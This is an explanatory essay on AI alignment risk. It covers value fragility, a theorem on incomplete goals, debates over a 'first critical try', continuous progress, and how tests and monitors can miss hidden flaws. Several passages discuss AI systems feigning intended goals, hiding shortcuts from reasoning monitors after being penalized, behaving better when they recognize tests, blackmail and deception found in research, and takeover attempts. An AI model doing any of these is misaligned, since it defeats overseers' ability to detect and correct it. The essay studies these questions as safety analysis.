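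Some people hope that an AI with millions of preferences would spend at least a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could interpret this preference in many ways. It could grant every wish, including one person's wish to destroy humanity. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. They use these examples to illustrate how many ways an AI could care about people slightly wrongly, and don't predict any of them.

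Yudkowsky made an earlier version of the argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagined a mind with almost every human value but no dislike of boredom, which might replay a single perfect experience until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether the discovery or friend was real. Yudkowsky claimed that several such omissions would each ruin the future, though not that every omission would.

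### A theorem about incomplete goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a mathematical version of this claim. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot has a goal that includes only some of these attributes, and it keeps changing the world to better meet that goal.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the system's goal includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and the other two at 7 each.

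| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score on the robot's goal | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete goal works well at first, because revenue and engagement start out low. After the second row, each further gain harms people more than it helps them. The last step raises the robot's score by 0.14 and lowers the total value by about 1.9.

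According to the theorem, optimizing a fixed incomplete goal eventually lowers the world's value to or below any given level, however low. This holds whichever attributes the goal omits and however the robot pursues it, but it requires two conditions.

The first condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for any given amount of value, the set of feasible states worth at least that amount is compact.) The condition fails if one good can make up for the loss of another without limit. Suppose people value two things, x and y, whose sum can't exceed zero, and the total value is x + y. A robot could then raise x and lower y by the same amount forever, and nobody would be worse off.

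The condition holds if shortages hurt more and more as they grow. Suppose people's dissatisfaction is instead e^(−x) + e^(−y). The best they can do is set both x and y to zero, which gives a dissatisfaction of 2. A robot that optimizes only x will push y as low as possible.

The second condition for an incomplete goal to be disastrous is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If y can't go below −1, dissatisfaction rises only to about 3.1, but if y can fall to −10, it rises to about 22,000. When both conditions hold, a goal that covers 99 of the 100 things people value can end as badly as a goal that covers one.

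### How small errors differ from missing values

Katja Grace (2022) replies in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that removing a value completely is a strange test of fragility. A face drawn without a nose looks terrible, but leaving out the nose is a mistake a child makes when drawing from memory. Image generators trained on many photographs almost never make it. Grace thinks that forgetting boredom is likewise a mistake a person would make when writing down human values from memory, and that an AI trained on a lot of data would be more likely to get each value slightly wrong.

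The two-good example supports this distinction. Suppose the robot does care about y, but gives it only a fraction w of the weight that people give it. It then chooses the point where e^(−x) = w e^(−y), and people's dissatisfaction is √w + 1/√w.

| Weight the robot gives to y | People's dissatisfaction |
|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.12 |
| 0.1 | 3.48 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 |
| 0 | No limit, if y has no floor |

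Halving the weight does very little harm, and even a tenth of the correct weight is far better than none. In this example, the outcome worsens gradually with errors in the weight and drops sharply only as the weight approaches zero.

Grace also argues that human values form a region rather than a point, since humans don't all share the same values. A future decided by an AI with values inside that region would be no worse, on average, than one decided by other people. Incentives widen the acceptable region further, since even very bad people mostly behave well when it is in their interest, although Grace expects this to work less well on more capable AIs. Showing that nobody can align AI perfectly is therefore not enough to establish doom. The outcome depends on how close an AI's values need to be to human values, which nobody knows.

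The same flawed goal also does less damage if the system doesn't pursue it to extremes. Grace expects customers to want AI that achieves a lot without always looking for strange new ways to achieve more, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules. In the content example, a robot that stopped at the second row would have done only good.

The harm from an error in a reward depends on where the error falls as well as on its size, so a small error can still be disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that give a little credit for reaching a stepping stone as well as for reaching the real goal. In its main example, the real goal gives a large reward, M, but an agent that goes for it then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The flawed reward also gives M/20 for every step spent at the stepping stone. If the agent could reach the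 real goal only once every 100 steps, it would average M/100 per step. It gets five times as much by staying at the stepping stone forever, so it never reaches the real goal.

Grace accepts that the argument about small errors would fail if training accidentally produced an AI that had quite different goals, understood its situation and pretended to have the intended goals. Its values could then be arbitrarily far from human values, however well it imitated them.

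In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley similarly distinguishes knowing human values from caring about them. He thinks language models have largely solved the problem of knowing, and that the most important value, not killing all humans, is very simple anyway. The danger of extinction comes from an AI that understands this value but doesn't care about it. Grace's comparison with faces is therefore stronger evidence that AI can learn what people want than that it will act on it.

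### Could a near miss be worse than a clear failure?

Most models of the race count every catastrophe as equally bad. Brian Tomasik questions this in an essay on near misses on the website Reducing Suffering. An AI with no interest in minds might kill everyone and fill the universe with something pointless, but nobody would be left to suffer. An AI with nearly the right values might keep enormous numbers of people or other minds in existence under terrible conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a milder version, in which an AI builds people a small world and satisfies all their apparent preferences, including those for spite and vengeance.

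Tomasik compares the effect of alignment research to a Laffer curve, on which tax revenue first rises with the tax rate and then falls. Some research might increase expected suffering by turning clear failures into near misses, while further research would reduce it by turning near misses into successes. Suppose a research programme moves five percentage points of probability from clear failure (extinction) to a near miss, and one point from clear failure to success. It does more harm than good if a near miss is worse than extinction by more than a fifth of the amount by which success is better than extinction.

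That claim is about some near misses, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely they are. Dearnaley also sees a risk of suffering from an AI that cares about people but misunderstands them, but thinks people might survive it. If the AI also accepted correction, people could fix the problem.

Correction also changes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result. If people can replace the robot's goal at regular intervals, they can always direct it toward the attributes that matter most at the time. In the content example, the designers would start with revenue and engagement, then switch the system off at the second row, where all four attributes matter equally and total value is at its maximum. This keeps the gains from the first goal and avoids the harm it would have done if left alone.

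This solution also requires that the robot not waste resources, because a robot that destroyed a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue could do net harm before anyone reacted. It must change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and it must not stop them from changing its goal. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI's willingness to be corrected matters much more than a perfect list of human values, but they don't expect that willingness to last as AI becomes more capable.

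### The argument from before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a period before AI could kill everyone if it preferred to and a period after. As they explain in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, researchers have to align an AI in the first period, and the alignment has to carry over to the second. Researchers can experiment on weak systems as much as they like, but they can never thoroughly test their methods under the conditions of the second period. Yudkowsky wrote earlier, in *AGI Ruin*, that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

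*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe, to illustrate the problem. The probe went silent 330 days after its launch in September 1992, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked past a valve during the long flight, collected in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had built many rockets and valves, but they could not reach the probe to repair it.

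*A central AI alignment problem* uses human evolution as another example. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, and for most of history their appetites for food and sex led them to do so fairly well. Once people could understand what those appetites were for, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their goal. By analogy, an AI's good behavior could depend on its limited abilities and disappear when those abilities grow.

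Yudkowsky and Soares guess that machine intelligence has threshold effects, but they say their argument doesn't depend on them. In their book's fictional scenario, the AI that causes the disaster is not far beyond human level. They think that if progress were slow, researchers would learn a great deal about weak AIs, but many critical differences would remain between those AIs and the first one that nobody could stop.

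### The case for continuous progress

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, by contrast, the computer scientist Boaz Barak predicts that there will be no discrete "AGI moment". He expects AI to be much better at some tasks than others and companies to adopt it at different speeds, so people may recognize AGI only in retrospect, as they do with recessions. He also expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of present ones, so what researchers learn now will remain useful. He doubts that a safety method that shows no sign of working today will suddenly work later.

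Barak doubts that a single brilliant idea will make AI safe. He compares AI safety to computer security, which depends on many layers of defence and on infrastructure that people build long before they need it. Finding a software flaw helps little if nobody can send out the repair securely. Even known repairs spread slowly. In 1996, researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data hasn't changed, but many systems still used it in 2020.

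This graded picture is still worrying. Barak draws a comparison with commercial aviation, where about one flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but where deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100. At that pace, ten years of work would reduce the danger by a factor of only about 2.5. Continuous progress also leaves no period in which an AI with an expert researcher's abilities could solve alignment before anyone deployed powerful agents. Barak expects that by the time such an AI exists, AI will be in wide use, including in places where it could do great harm.

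Several people in the field think successive models give developers enough chances to correct their mistakes. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety in December 2025, told Transformer that alignment is easier than expected "because we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models are so expensive, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one model to the next has so far been smooth. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also argues that safeguards can evolve along with the models. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent.

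Critics of the "first critical try" make a similar point about small failures. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes Carlsmith's remark that people can still learn from failures that don't end the world, including by catching AIs that try to take over. An AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10 percent chance of success because it expects stronger rivals to appear soon. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that this could warn people, but adds that an AI with a 95 percent chance of success would still face a very different situation.

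People disagree about how much a longer period of near-human AI would help. One commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, thought that three years of working with such systems would make a takeover about three times less likely. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists questions the book leaves open, including what happens before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

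The optimists at AI companies also accept that strong systems may be different. Leike said in early 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Models have become much stronger since then, but his concern was how to supervise a system that is smarter than its supervisors, which Evan Hubinger, a colleague at Anthropic, also called the crucial problem. Amodei expects problems to be especially likely when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because many more actions, including deception, then become possible. The opportunity to escape control could therefore appear quite suddenly even if capability rises smoothly.

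### How much correction depends on what stays hidden

A simple model shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose an AI has a flaw that will cause a catastrophe if it survives until AI is too powerful to correct. If the flaw is visible in weaker systems, developers have a 30 percent chance of finding and removing it in each generation of models. If it is hidden, it appears only when an AI could get away with acting on it. The table gives the chance that the flaw survives.

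| Chance that the flaw is hidden | After 1 generation | After 3 | After 6 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 34% | 12% | 1% |
| 50% | 85% | 67% | 56% | 51% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 91% | 90% |

In the top row, each generation of testing and repair makes people safer, and slowing down to allow more generations would help a lot. In the bottom row, twelve generations achieve almost nothing, though developers would still fix many visible faults and might believe they were making steady progress. Garriga-Alonso's argument fits the top row, and Yudkowsky and Soares's fits the bottom. Research that exposes hidden flaws moves the world toward the top row. This is one purpose of "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately misalign to study the problem and test remedies.

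The model also assumes that a repair really removes the flaw. Some repairs may only teach an AI to stop showing it.

### What tests of a model can show

Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. Before the penalty, the model takes 100 shortcuts in a set of tests and mentions 90 of them. Afterwards, it takes 80 and mentions 50. Someone checking the reasoning for shortcuts would miss 10% of them before the penalty and 37.5% after it.

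Counting only the shortcuts that the model mentioned would show a fall of 44 percent, although the total fell by only 20 percent and the number of hidden shortcuts tripled. If three in ten repairs in the simple model above only hide the flaw, even a flaw that starts out visible has a 38 percent chance of surviving six generations, instead of 12 percent.

The evidence from real models is mixed. An article in Transformer reports that research designed to provoke misbehavior has found blackmail, deception and cheating. But Greenblatt says in the same article that basic methods for using AI to help oversee other AI have worked better than he expected, although researchers have put less effort into them than he had hoped.

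A new model can also improve in some ways and get worse in others. For example, it might take fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks, but more often fail to mention obstacles that blocked its work and be better at recognizing when it is being tested.

Whether the new model is safer depends on how much weight each result gets. A company that cares mainly about improper actions at work would see progress, while one that relies on the model's own reports would see a setback. The results can also affect one another. If the model behaves better partly because it recognizes when it is being tested, the fall in improper actions during tests overstates the improvement in ordinary use.

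A graded model combines the different parts of safety into one number, S. This simplification is reasonable if those parts tend to improve together, but it misleads if training improves one at the expense of another, because S could then appear to rise while the hazard stayed the same.

### Can anyone say how much of alignment is done?

Dearnaley also gives a single number, guessing that researchers are 10 to 20 percent of the way to solving alignment. He compared effort and apparent progress, and did not measure safety directly. By his lowest estimate, people have put about 3,600 person-years into AI safety. Engineers had put that much into steam-engine safety by around 1870, when they had the safety valve and most of the basic physics but between 75 and 88 percent of the detailed work remained. Dearnaley thinks it would be slightly optimistic to say that alignment has reached the same stage.

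The comparison assumes that alignment consists mostly of adding precautions, patching holes and studying failures. Dearnaley thinks it probably does, and expects it to resemble nuclear or aviation safety more than cryptography. But he can't rule out that success needs an abstract discovery that almost nobody is working on. In that case, researchers might be 15 percent of the way through the work they can see and no closer to a solution.

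Even an accurate percentage of alignment work completed wouldn't measure the percentage of risk removed. In 1954, rocketry had received less than 1 percent of the effort it would eventually take to reach the Moon. Most informed observers would have predicted a landing decades or generations later, but it came after 15 years because the US government paid for an enormous expansion of the work. Until then, the chance of landing people on the Moon with existing rockets was zero.

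### Why better test scores may not mean less catastrophic risk

Suppose four successive models misbehave in 8, 4, 2 and 1 percent of tests. If the tests resemble the situations that could lead to catastrophe, the risk may be halving each time too. But suppose there is a 20 percent chance that all four models share a flaw that appears only when a takeover would succeed. The test scores would be the same, and the risk would never fall below 20 percent.

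Conversely, a company could reduce the risk without changing a model's test scores, by giving it less access to important systems or watching it more closely. Flat scores are therefore weak evidence that safety work has stopped helping.

A more informative experiment would take a safety method developed on one generation of models and apply it, unchanged, to the next. If the method kept working, that would be some evidence that safety knowledge carries over to stronger systems. After ten successes, a rule of thumb called Laplace's rule of succession gives about a one in twelve chance of failure on the eleventh attempt. But the rule applies only if the eleventh step is like the first ten, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the step to an AI nobody can stop is different from the earlier steps.
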